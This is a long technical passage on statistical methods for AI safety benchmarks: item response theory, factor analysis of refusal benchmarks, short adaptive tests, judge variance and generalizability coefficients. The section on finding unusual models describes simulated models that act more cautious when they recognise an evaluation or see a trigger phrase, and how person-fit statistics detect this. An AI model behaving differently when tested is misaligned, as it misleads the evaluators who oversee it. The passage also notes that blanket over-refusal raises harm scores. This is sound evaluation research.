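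*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with the same unsafe rate can have different estimated abilities. For example, a test might have ten prompts of difficulty 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with a discrimination of 0.5. If model A fails only one of the prompts with a discrimination of 2, and model B fails only one of those with 0.5, both have an unsafe rate of 10%. Under the usual assumption that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, A's estimated ability is 0.8 and B's is 1.2.

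When every model answers the same prompts, a model's estimated safety depends only on the total discrimination of the prompts it passed, so it makes no difference whether the prompts it failed were easy or hard. Difficulty matters when models answer different prompts, because the estimate can then adjust for one model having had a harder set.

### How much one prompt can reveal

The information that a prompt provides about a model with ability $\theta$ is

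$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P),$$

and the standard error of the estimated ability is one over the square root of the total:

$$\text{SE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}.$$

A prompt with a discrimination of 2 gives information of $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ for a model at the prompt's difficulty. For a model two units below that, the chance of a safe response is only 1.8%, and the information falls to about 0.07. The information is equally low for a model two units above, which almost always responds safely. A prompt with a discrimination of 0.5 never gives more than 0.0625, so it takes at least 16 of them to match the first prompt's maximum.

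When 25 prompts discriminate sharply between models and their difficulty exactly matches a model's safety level, the standard error of that model's estimated level is 0.2. For a model two units away on the same scale, the same prompts give a standard error of 0.75. A prompt set can therefore rank average models well but very safe models badly, which is a problem if buyers mostly want to compare very safe models.

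### Do safety benchmarks measure one ability?

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, sent 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to 192 language models. They dropped the prompts that every model passed or every model failed, then fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark. This gave each language model an ability estimate on up to eight benchmarks. For the 134 models with a complete set of scores, they then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why abilities on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

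One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The statistical criteria didn't fully agree on the number. Some favored three factors and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. They use three to describe the results:

| Benchmark | Rewards | Scored by | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
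| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
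| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests appropriately | String matching | Contextual harm |

The first four rows are the most useful for anyone reading a ranking. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models similarly. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), which means that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. A developer could improve a HarmBench score just by making a model refuse more of everything.

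For this reason, the scores partly cancel out when all eight benchmarks are averaged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 random prompts predicted the ranking of models on this average with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation rose to 0.82 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that it pointed the same way as the harm benchmarks. The reversed average is easier to estimate, but models score higher on it by over-refusing, so it would be odd to call it a safety score.

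### Could shared scoring explain the factors?

The name "contextual harm" is based on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. AdvBench's requests come with little context, so it belongs with HarmBench in content. It shares its scoring method with Health-ORSC, and they are the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the response.

Shared scoring alone could create a factor. If both benchmarks score responses by matching stock refusal phrases, both will mislabel a model that declines in unusual words, and the two abilities will correlate whatever the prompts are about. The effect could be large, since Gringras found that a refusal-phrase program agreed poorly with a judge model on the same responses.

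The other factors also match how the benchmarks are scored. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use language models as judges, and the two in the truthfulness factor use a classifier and a text-similarity model. Grouping the benchmarks by content would put both AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer in the wrong factor, and it is hard to see why a set of harmful requests should measure truthfulness.

With only eight benchmarks, some of this could be coincidence. If the factors had nothing to do with scoring, the two string-matched benchmarks would have a 1 in 14 chance of forming one of the two pairs. The classifier and the similarity model were also grouped as the same kind of scorer only after the result was known.

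However, the contextual-harm factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65, so AdvBench and HarmBench do seem to share a good deal despite their different scorers. Shared scoring is also unlikely to explain the whole trade-off with over-refusal. A judge that mistook a model's hedged answers for refusals would raise its HarmBench score and lower its OR-Bench-Hard score, but it would have to make that mistake very often to produce a correlation of −0.7.

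Re-scoring the saved AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge would directly test whether the third factor comes from string matching. If AdvBench then joined the refusal factor, the third factor would be mostly an artifact. Factor analysis is meant to catch such artifacts, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends it for checking whether a benchmark measures the intended capability or irrelevant features such as formatting. Until someone re-scores the responses, I would trust the trade-off between refusing and answering much more than the label on the third factor.

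### More than one ability within HarmBench

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a split within a single benchmark, using the HarmBench results of 81 models from HELM Safety. The same two judge models scored every response, so different scorers couldn't explain a split. The researchers counted a response as safe only if both judges gave it full marks. They had also hoped to study three similar prompt sets, but models passed 92% to 94% of the prompts in those sets, which left too little variation to analyze.

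The researchers hid a fifth of the labels, fitted IRT models to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden ones. The best model with a single ability gave the correct label an average probability of 72% (a geometric mean, calculated from the published log-loss). A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright requests raised this to 77%. A model with separate abilities for HarmBench's seven harm categories did only slightly better than that.

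Ability on copyright requests had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with ability on direct and contextual requests, which had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorized it, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. HarmBench's total score therefore combines different abilities, and one model can beat another because they differ in whether they reproduce song lyrics.

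The evidence for a split among the other prompts is weaker. With the copyright prompts removed, using two abilities instead of one raised the typical probability only from 75% to 76%. The fitting may also have gone wrong. On the full set, the two-parameter model with one ability fitted the training data worse than a simpler model that gives every prompt the same discrimination. That shouldn't happen, because the simpler model is a special case of the two-parameter one. Stewart and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by using a different single-ability model, but their comparison without copyright prompts relies on the two-parameter model.

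The researchers also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models. If HarmBench measures one ability, models from the two developers with the same ability should be equally likely to pass any given prompt. Thirteen of the 398 prompts failed this check. When the researchers matched models on the separate abilities instead, only one did. Most of the apparent developer differences may therefore come from mixing several abilities in one score. But the comparison had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and matching models within a type of prompt can also hide a real difference between developers on that type.

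### Shorter tests

If a few prompts provide most of the information, evaluators can skip the rest. An adaptive test starts with an estimate of average ability, sends the model the prompt that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate from the response, and repeats. Safer models soon get harder prompts. A fixed short test gives every model the same prompts, chosen to be informative across the range of models.

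Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried both on six benchmarks. They fitted the prompts' parameters on most of the models, then ranked ten held-out models with a short test. They compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. The table shows the shortest adaptive test that reached a correlation of 0.90 and the results of other tests of the same length.

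| Benchmark | All prompts | Prompts used | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

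The adaptive test saved 99.9% of the prompts on AIR-Bench, but on HarmBench, 17 random prompts did as well as 17 carefully chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive test had not reached it with 3,000. Only 29 models had SafetyBench results, which left 19 for estimating the parameters of more than 11,000 prompts, and that probably contributed to the adaptive test's failure.

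Two rankings can also differ in many places and still have a correlation of 0.90. If first place in a list of ten swapped with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94. A short test that reaches 0.90 can separate the top of a ranking from the bottom, but it can't reliably order neighbors.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got similar results on held-out models. About ten adaptive prompts recovered the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage over random selection faded quickly, and with 50 prompts random selection estimated the full score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. They also built a fixed 25-prompt test for each factor:

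| Factor | Rank correlation, chosen prompts | Rank correlation, random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

These tests would suit a developer who wants to check a model every day during training. They are much less suitable for a public ranking, partly because a developer could easily train a model on 25 known prompts.

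A more basic limit is that both studies evaluate a short test by how well it reproduces the full score. If the judge scores responses as safe because they apologize, a good short test will reproduce that error with fewer prompts. WMDP, for example, asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe. A model that doesn't know the biology would therefore rank as safe on both the full test and a good short version.

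### Can IRT separate the safest models?

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that IRT can distinguish between models whose raw scores are all close to perfect. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of prompts, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can be almost five units apart on the ability scale.

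With 1,000 prompts, those scores mean 43 unsafe responses and 1. To see where the five units come from, suppose that all the prompts were identical, with a discrimination of 0.78 and a difficulty chosen to match the published range. The model would then give these abilities:

| Unsafe responses out of 1,000 | Ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
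| 1 | 6.1 | 1.3 |

Identical prompts provide no information beyond the raw count of failures, yet they reproduce the whole five-unit gap. The formula magnifies differences at the top of the scale, so going from 2 failures to 1 raises ability by 0.9, about 30 times as much as going from 44 to 43. About three of the five units come from the difference between 10 failures and 1, which is only nine responses.

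The large gaps between the top models depend on a few prompts. One failure against ten is reasonable evidence that two models differ, but one against two is almost none, and this is just as clear from the raw counts. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response, the best model could drop from 6.1 to 5.2. On HarmBench, the 19 models that score between 95% and 100% have at most 20 unsafe responses each, and on the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests, a model above 95% has at most four.

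The stretched scale has some merit, since cutting failures from 2% to 1% halves the harm, while cutting them from 42% to 41% barely reduces it. But rankings by ability were nearly the same as rankings by raw score, with correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. For a model with no failures, the labels put no upper limit on ability, and the estimate is finite only because of the assumption that extreme abilities are rare.

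### What the estimates depend on

Human exams often have thousands of test-takers for each question, but on HarmBench, Spagliardi and colleagues had to estimate each prompt's difficulty and discrimination from 77 labels. With so few labels, every model above some ability may happen to pass a prompt while every model below it fails, and the best-fitting discrimination is then infinite.

The usual remedy is a prior that makes extreme values unlikely. To test how much this helps, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models randomly into two halves. They used one half to find the 25 most discriminating prompts and the other to re-estimate those prompts' discrimination. Without priors, the prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%, so chance still inflates the estimates for the prompts that look best.

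*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Classical fitting methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while faster methods could give unreliable rankings and prompt parameters when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. Spagliardi's and Stewart's teams both used variational inference, which was one of the methods tested. With very few models, it may be better not to fit the two-parameter model. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) had only seven models, and instead of fitting it, checked whether those that did well on each scenario also did well on the others.

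The number of models also overstates how many independent test-takers there are. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) started with 1,000 models from a public leaderboard and found 869 distinct ones, which came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. Of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, 36 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. If Qwen models respond to certain prompts in the same unusual way, those prompts may seem to measure a general ability when they mostly separate Qwen models from the rest.

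Near-duplicate prompts make the standard error of an ability estimate too small, as they do for an unsafe rate. The formula assumes that responses to different prompts are unrelated once ability is accounted for. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a method for building scoring criteria, lists this among the assumptions that need checking and recommends bootstrap intervals for the estimates.

Judge errors also affect the prompts' estimated parameters. A prompt will look difficult if the judge wrongly flags most responses to it, and uninformative if the judge labels them almost at random. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a possible sign of a different error on HarmBench, where an item response model with a minimum pass rate for each prompt fitted slightly better by one criterion. They suggest that the judge may be lenient on some prompts, which would let even the least safe models pass. A judge's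 preference for certain styles would be harder to notice, because a prompt that separates polite models from blunt ones could have high discrimination and be among the first chosen for a short test.

A prompt's difficulty and discrimination therefore depend on the group of models and the judge. In their plain-language summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers say that future models will need a new calibration.

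### Finding faulty prompts

IRT can also help find mistakes in a benchmark. If better models are less likely to get the expected label on a question, the question or its answer key may be flawed.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to 20,986 multiple-choice questions with 114 models. Many of the questions asked which of several responses was best. For each question, they fitted one curve on which the strongest models almost always agree with the answer key and another on which those models almost never do. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

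Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong answer key, excluding those with no clear answer. The five safety subsets had 4% to 7% of their analyzed questions flagged. These figures depend on another language model, GPT-5.4, which decided whether each key was wrong. Precision among the 100 most suspicious questions also fell when fewer models were used, from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

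A flag is a reason for a person to check the question. Sometimes the answer key is right and the strong models share a misconception, and the labels alone can't distinguish this from a wrong key.

Applying this to a set of harmful requests takes care, because the "better" models there are the ones that get more safe labels. Suppose the set includes a barely harmful request for tips on adult dating apps. Careful models might answer it, get an unsafe label, and do worse on it than models that refuse anything to do with sex. An audit should flag such a prompt, but Fonseca Rivera's and Spagliardi's teams both used priors that allow only positive discriminations, so in their results the prompt would look uninformative instead of backwards. A benchmark designer who wants to find faulty prompts should allow negative values, or at least check the correlation between each prompt's labels and the scores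 on the rest of the set.

### Finding unusual models

Person-fit statistics help identify models whose responses are inconsistent with each other, by comparing the probability of a model's whole pattern of labels with what is normal for a model of that ability. For example, if a model has an ability of 0 and two prompts have discriminations of 2 and difficulties of −2 and 2, the model is about 3,000 times as likely to pass the easy prompt and fail the hard one as to do the reverse. Both patterns give an unsafe rate of 50%.

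An improbable pattern of responses can be a sign of contamination, or of a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether they could detect such behavior by instructing models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. With a threshold set to flag 10% of normal models, they caught 90% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious only in its weakest harm category, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase set off the caution.

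When the model was extra cautious on every prompt, the statistic detected only 35% of runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate detected 84% of these runs, but that requires an estimate from before the behavior began. The statistic would probably also miss a model that recognizes every prompt in a benchmark as a test, for the same reason.

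Even a statistic that works well can produce many false alarms. If 5% of models behaved differently on part of a test, and the statistic detected 90% of them but also flagged about 10% of the other models, only about a third of the flagged models would be real cases. Some of the others might just have an unusual mix of abilities, such as being strict about weapons and relaxed about copyright, which an item response model with a single ability can't represent.

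## Which sources of error matter most when they are measured together?

Larsen repeated the same prompts and Zhang reworded a judge's instruction, and each held most other things fixed. Experiments like these can show that a source of error exists, but not which source an evaluator should spend money on reducing. A 3-point difference between judges may be the largest error in a score or a trivial one, depending on how much the score would change with other prompts.

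Generalizability theory puts the sources of error on a common scale. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement, and education researchers use it for exams that several people grade.

### Crossing the sources

The theory works best with a crossed design, in which every judge labels every response several times under each wording of the judge instruction. The evaluator can then divide the variation in the labels into variance components, one for each source of error and one for each interaction between sources.

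Two judges labeling the same 100 responses can disagree in two ways. If judge A flags 10 responses and judge B flags the same 10 plus 5 more, B is stricter. If each flags 10 but only 4 are the same, the judges are equally strict but disagree about 12 responses, which is an interaction between judges and responses. The repeated labels help separate this interaction from random noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that the two are indistinguishable when each combination has only one label.

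Suppose an unsafe rate is an average over $n_i$ responses, $n_j$ judges, $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ repeats. Its variance is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{iw}^2}{n_i n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{jw}^2}{n_j n_w} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j n_w n_r},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between responses, $\sigma_{ij}^2$ the interaction between responses and judges, and so on, with $\sigma_e^2$ for whatever is left. More prompts shrink only the terms with $n_i$ underneath. The terms for judges, for wordings and for their interaction stay as large as they were.

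Simpler versions leave out most of these terms. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), for example, makes the same two-part split as Miller, between the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. That is enough for a test with an answer key, but in a safety score the judge is another source of error.

### Why more prompts can make an interval worse

A hypothetical model has an unsafe rate of 10%, averaged over many equally acceptable judges. Some judges are stricter than others, so the rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across judges. An evaluator picks one judge and computes the usual 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for the choice of prompts.

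| Prompts | Usual interval | True standard error | How often the interval contains 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 4.2 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 3.1 points | 45% |
| 12,000 | ±0.5 points | 3.0 points | 14% |

The interval narrows around the rate this one judge would give, which is usually not 10%. Three judges and 1,000 prompts would reduce the true standard error to 2.0 points, which is lower than a single judge could reach with any number of prompts.

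Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If it is the unsafe rate according to one named judge, the usual interval is fine. Even the average over many judges may differ from the true rate, since they may all share a bias.

Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons per model, but at 2,000 they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Intervals that accounted for variation across judges and wordings contained that average at least 95% of the time.

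### Fifty thousand labels on AILuminate prompts

Messing also ran a crossed experiment on safety labels. Four chatbots (GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) answered 36 of AILuminate's demonstration prompts, three per harm category. Messing dropped three responses, leaving 141. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged every response eight times under each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, producing 50,760 labels.

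The five wordings were versions of the judge instruction. Nobody reworded the harmful requests, so the experiment did not test whether the four models would have responded differently to paraphrases of them.

The table gives the share of variance from each source, first for a single label and then for the average over all judges, wordings and repeats.

| Source of variation | Share for one label | Share for the average |
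|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Repeated labels differ | 28.5% | under 0.5% |
| Responses differ within a harm category | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Harm categories differ | 4.2% | under 5% |
| Wording changes the labels of particular responses | 4.0% | under 5% |
| Some judges are stricter overall | left out | 43.8% |
| Wording makes particular judges stricter | within the other 1.2% | 12.4% |
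| Wording makes all judges stricter | within the other 1.2% | under 0.5% |

The two figures of 44% are easy to confuse. For a single label, the largest source of error is disagreement about particular responses. Averaging over 141 responses and three judges divides the variance of that disagreement by 423. A judge's general strictness shifts every response in the same direction, so its variance is divided only by 3. Strictness is therefore the largest source of error in the average, even though it has very little effect on any one label.

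We can estimate from the shares and the overall safe rate of 94.2% that judges' general strictness varied by roughly 2 percentage points, and the effect of wording on a particular judge's strictness by roughly 2.5. A score from one judge and one wording would therefore have an error with a standard deviation of about 3 points that more prompts couldn't reduce, when the unsafe rate is only 5.8%. Consistent with this, when Messing tried all 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature, the usual 95% interval from a single combination contained the overall average only 80% of the time.

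### How far to trust the shares

The most obvious weakness is that there were only three judges. If judge effects are normally distributed, a variance estimated from three judges has a 95% interval from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. The three judge-related components make up 73% of the variance of the average, and their combined share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped each judge in turn. No single judge was responsible for the result, but this check can't show how different a fourth judge would be.

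The experiment also had few unsafe responses. The unsafe rate was 5.8% of 141 responses, the equivalent of about eight, so the largest component for a single label could depend on a few disputed cases. In a follow-up with 24 of AILuminate's items, the same three judges' disagreement about particular responses accounted for 23.8% of the variance instead of 44.2%. The figure was 28.3% for three open-weight judges and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that weak judges aren't the cause of the disagreement. That may be right, but if the subset was like the full set, it contained one or two unsafe responses, and a single dispute could change these percentages a lot.

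The results for individual harm categories are weaker still, because each category has only three prompts. The 141 responses also came from 36 prompts, so there are fewer independent cases for generalizing to new prompts than the analysis assumes.

MLCommons, the maker of AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work, though the finding doesn't obviously favor it. Version 1.0 of AILuminate averaged over several judges, but since version 1.2 the benchmark has used a deterministic evaluator that MLCommons trained. The experiment tested neither evaluation method, so its percentages don't describe the error in official AILuminate grades.

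### Does the statistical model change the answer?

The shares for a single label come from a linear model, which treats a rise from 1% to 2% the same as a rise from 50% to 51%. Messing considers this adequate when 30% to 70% of labels are safe, and the simulations supporting the method didn't cover safe rates above 90%. For rates like 94%, the recommended check is a logistic model, which uses the logarithm of the odds.

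Under the logistic model, the share of variance from judges disagreeing about particular responses rises from 44.2% to 87.0%. Most of this increase comes from the change of scale, so it does not mean that the problem has doubled. A logistic model fixes the variance of the random noise in a label at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3. If that is 1.8% of the total, as reported, then the disagreement between judges has a variance of about 159 and a standard deviation of 12.6 on the log-odds scale. An increase of one standard deviation would multiply the odds of an unsafe label by about 300,000.

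A number that large is a sign that each judge almost always gives the same label to the same response. When a judge labels a response safe 120 times out of 120, the best-fitting log-odds are infinite, and small differences in probability near 0% or 100% become enormous on the log-odds scale. Under both models, disagreement between judges about particular responses is the largest source of variation in a single label, and the 87% has little meaning beyond that.

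### If wording hardly matters, why did Zhang find 20-point swings?

Messing attributes about 4% of the variance in a label to wording that changes the labels of particular responses, while Zhang found that rewording alone could move one model's unsafe rate by 20 points. These results are much closer than they look, because Messing's figure is a share of variance and Zhang's is a maximum swing.

A source of error can change the unsafe rate substantially and still account for only a small share of the variance in individual labels. Suppose three wordings of a judge's prompt give unsafe rates of 15%, 25% and 35% for the same responses, a spread that most people would call unusable. The variance between the three rates is 0.0067, and the variance of a single label with a 25% unsafe rate is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, so wording accounts for only 3.6% of the label variance. Individual labels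 differ mainly because some responses are harmful and others aren't, which makes almost any other source look small.

The share for the average can also understate the error in a score from one judge and one wording. Wording that made all judges stricter contributed under 0.5%, but wording that made particular judges stricter contributed 12.4% even after averaging over five wordings and three judges. With one judge and one wording, that component would be 15 times as large. If a judge's rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest and lowest of five wordings will typically be about 6 points apart, which is a large range for an unsafe rate near 6%.

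The responses also differed. Because 94% of the labels were "safe", probably few responses were borderline enough for the wording to matter. Zhang's models complied more often, and much of the change came from copyright requests.

The estimated effect of wording also depends on which wordings are included. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Messing's paraphrases, and wordings from one language model may be more alike than those that independent researchers would write. In a separate analysis of MMLU, the general-knowledge test, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average across four versions of the question prompt. Messing reasonably excluded a fifth version because it called for a different kind of answer. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including it and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%.

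### Projecting the error of other designs

An evaluator who has estimated the variance components can use the formula to calculate the standard error for designs that nobody has run. Generalizability theory calls this a decision study. Messing projected 360 designs for the AILuminate prompts, starting from the common practice of one judge, one wording and one label per response.

Using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the starting design and cut the remaining error by only about another 5%. On the same budget as the starting design, using fewer responses and more judges would cut the standard error by 9%.

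The published shares allow rough estimates for the designs in between. Using three judges with a single wording would cut the standard error by nearly 40% at three times the cost, so most of the benefit comes from adding judges. With one judge, doubling the responses would cut it by about 7%, and even unlimited responses would cut it by only about 14%.

However, this advice depends on the estimand. The supplement to Messing's paper has another projection, which leaves out judges' general strictness. In that projection, doubling the number of responses is the best single improvement and reduces the variance by 38.7%, compared with about a fifth when strictness is included. Evaluators who always use the same three judges, and only want to know how those judges would rate more responses, should therefore collect more responses, while those who want a result that would hold with other judges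 should add judges first.

Projections rank the options more reliably than they predict the exact error. Messing compared a $16 pilot study of political ideology ratings with the $75 experiment it was drawn from. The pilot ranked the main sources of error correctly for both scoring methods tested, but it underestimated the variance by 25.5% for one of them. In simulations, projecting from one type of model to another misestimated the variance by 55% or more, but led to the wrong choice of top improvement only 9% to 13% of the time.

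### From error to reliability

A standard error of 3 points is harmless if the models are 20 points apart and fatal if they are 2 points apart. The generalizability coefficient, $G$, compares the error with the real differences between models. Stanford AIMS Lab gives it, for models tested on $n_i$ prompts by $n_j$ judges, as

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mij,e}^2}{n_i n_j}}.$$

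Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the models' true scores, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is how much particular models do unusually well or badly on particular prompts, and $\sigma_{mj}^2$ is how much particular judges favor particular models. The last component is the three-way interaction and random noise. $G$ ranges from 0, when none of the differences in average scores are stable differences between models, to 1, when all of them are.

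The formula omits judges' general strictness because a judge that is equally strict with every model raises all their scores without changing their ranking. General strictness was the largest source of error in the AILuminate experiment, but it would matter only for a fixed threshold such as AILuminate's 0.1%, not for a ranking. For rankings, the important component is $\sigma_{mj}^2$, which Messing acknowledges the analysis doesn't estimate. The experiment pooled the responses of all four models, so we can't tell from it how often a change of judge would change their order.

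To see how the components trade off, let the models' true unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, so $\sigma_m^2 = 16$, and let $\sigma_{mi}^2 = 400$, $\sigma_{mj}^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_{mij,e}^2 = 300$.

| Prompts | Judges | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.90 |

With one judge, $G$ can't exceed 0.80 however many prompts there are. In this example, adding prompts helps more at first, since ten times as many prompts raise $G$ more than three times as many judges do, although they also cost more.

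### A reliability of 0.251, give or take almost everything

Gringras estimated $G$ for a composite safety score that averages four benchmarks, with models answering directly or through one of three scaffolds. The question was whether the models would keep their positions with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

The point estimate is low mainly because models that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another. This interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the random variance. The models' true composite scores had an estimated standard deviation of 2.6 points, which is smaller than the error of about 4.5 points. Gringras projected that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise $G$ to 0.51. By the same calculation, reaching 0.80 would take nearly 50 benchmarks of similar kinds.

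The interval is so wide because these results come from only five models. In a simplified calculation, where benchmarks are the only source of error and all effects are normally distributed, an estimate of 0.251 is plausible whether the true reliability is 0 or 0.80, a level many testing organizations would accept. With five models and four benchmarks, the estimate would be 0.251 or more about 31% of the time if the true reliability were 0, and 0.251 or less about 11% of the time if it were 0.80.

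The lower limit of exactly zero isn't special evidence of unreliability, because the method estimates the variance between models by subtraction. With few models the result is often negative, and analysts report it as zero. The upper limit offers little reassurance either, because Gringras resampled the models but kept the same four benchmarks, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark alone raised the estimate to 0.58.

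An earlier write-up by the same author, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave $G$ as 0.000 with an interval from 0.000 to 0.752, and concluded that no composite of these benchmarks achieves "non-zero measurement reliability". The interval doesn't support that conclusion because it includes values as high as 0.752.

The estimate changed because of errors in the data. Gringras later found that all 2,000 sycophancy responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that 66 of GPT-5.2's had been stored with the wrong prompt. Removing the Gemini responses left a gap in the crossed design, so the main analysis dropped Gemini, leaving five of the six models. On the data from before the exclusions, the new paper's method gives 0.00 with an interval up to 0.75, which matches the earlier result.

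The mislabelled responses probably lowered the first estimate a lot. They gave Gemini the worst sycophancy result of the six models, with only 6.0% of direct answers resisting the user's opinion, while its results on the other benchmarks were good. This contrast would look like a strong interaction between models and benchmarks. Keeping Gemini's valid results and using a method that allows for missing data gives a third estimate of 0.37, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.89. Removing one faulty block of data was enough to move the estimate from "none" to "some", but it barely changed the interval.

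Gringras now concludes that the evidence doesn't support basing deployment decisions on one composite score. This claim is much easier to defend than the earlier one, and it applies only to the composite. A score on one benchmark, or in one harm category, could be highly reliable even if averaging several such scores produces an unstable ranking.

### Mixed models and small categories

Analysts usually estimate variance components with a mixed model, a regression that includes both fixed and random effects. Fixed effects describe the particular things an analyst wants to compare, such as four named chatbots. Random effects describe things that represent a larger population, such as prompts, and the analyst mainly wants to know how much they vary. Messing used a linear mixed model and treated judges as fixed effects because evaluators choose them deliberately.

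In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues use a logistic version for benchmarks. In a simple form, the probability $p_{mi}$ of an unsafe response from model $m$ to prompt $i$ is given by

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \beta_m + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2),$$

where $\beta_m$ is the model's overall tendency to respond unsafely and $u_i$ is how much a prompt raises or lowers that tendency for every model. This is close to an IRT model in which all prompts discriminate equally. Repeated responses allow the analyst to separate variation between prompts from variation between responses to the same prompt, and therefore to give different uncertainties for benchmark and generalized accuracy. A safety benchmark would need further terms for judges, which this two-part split doesn't include.

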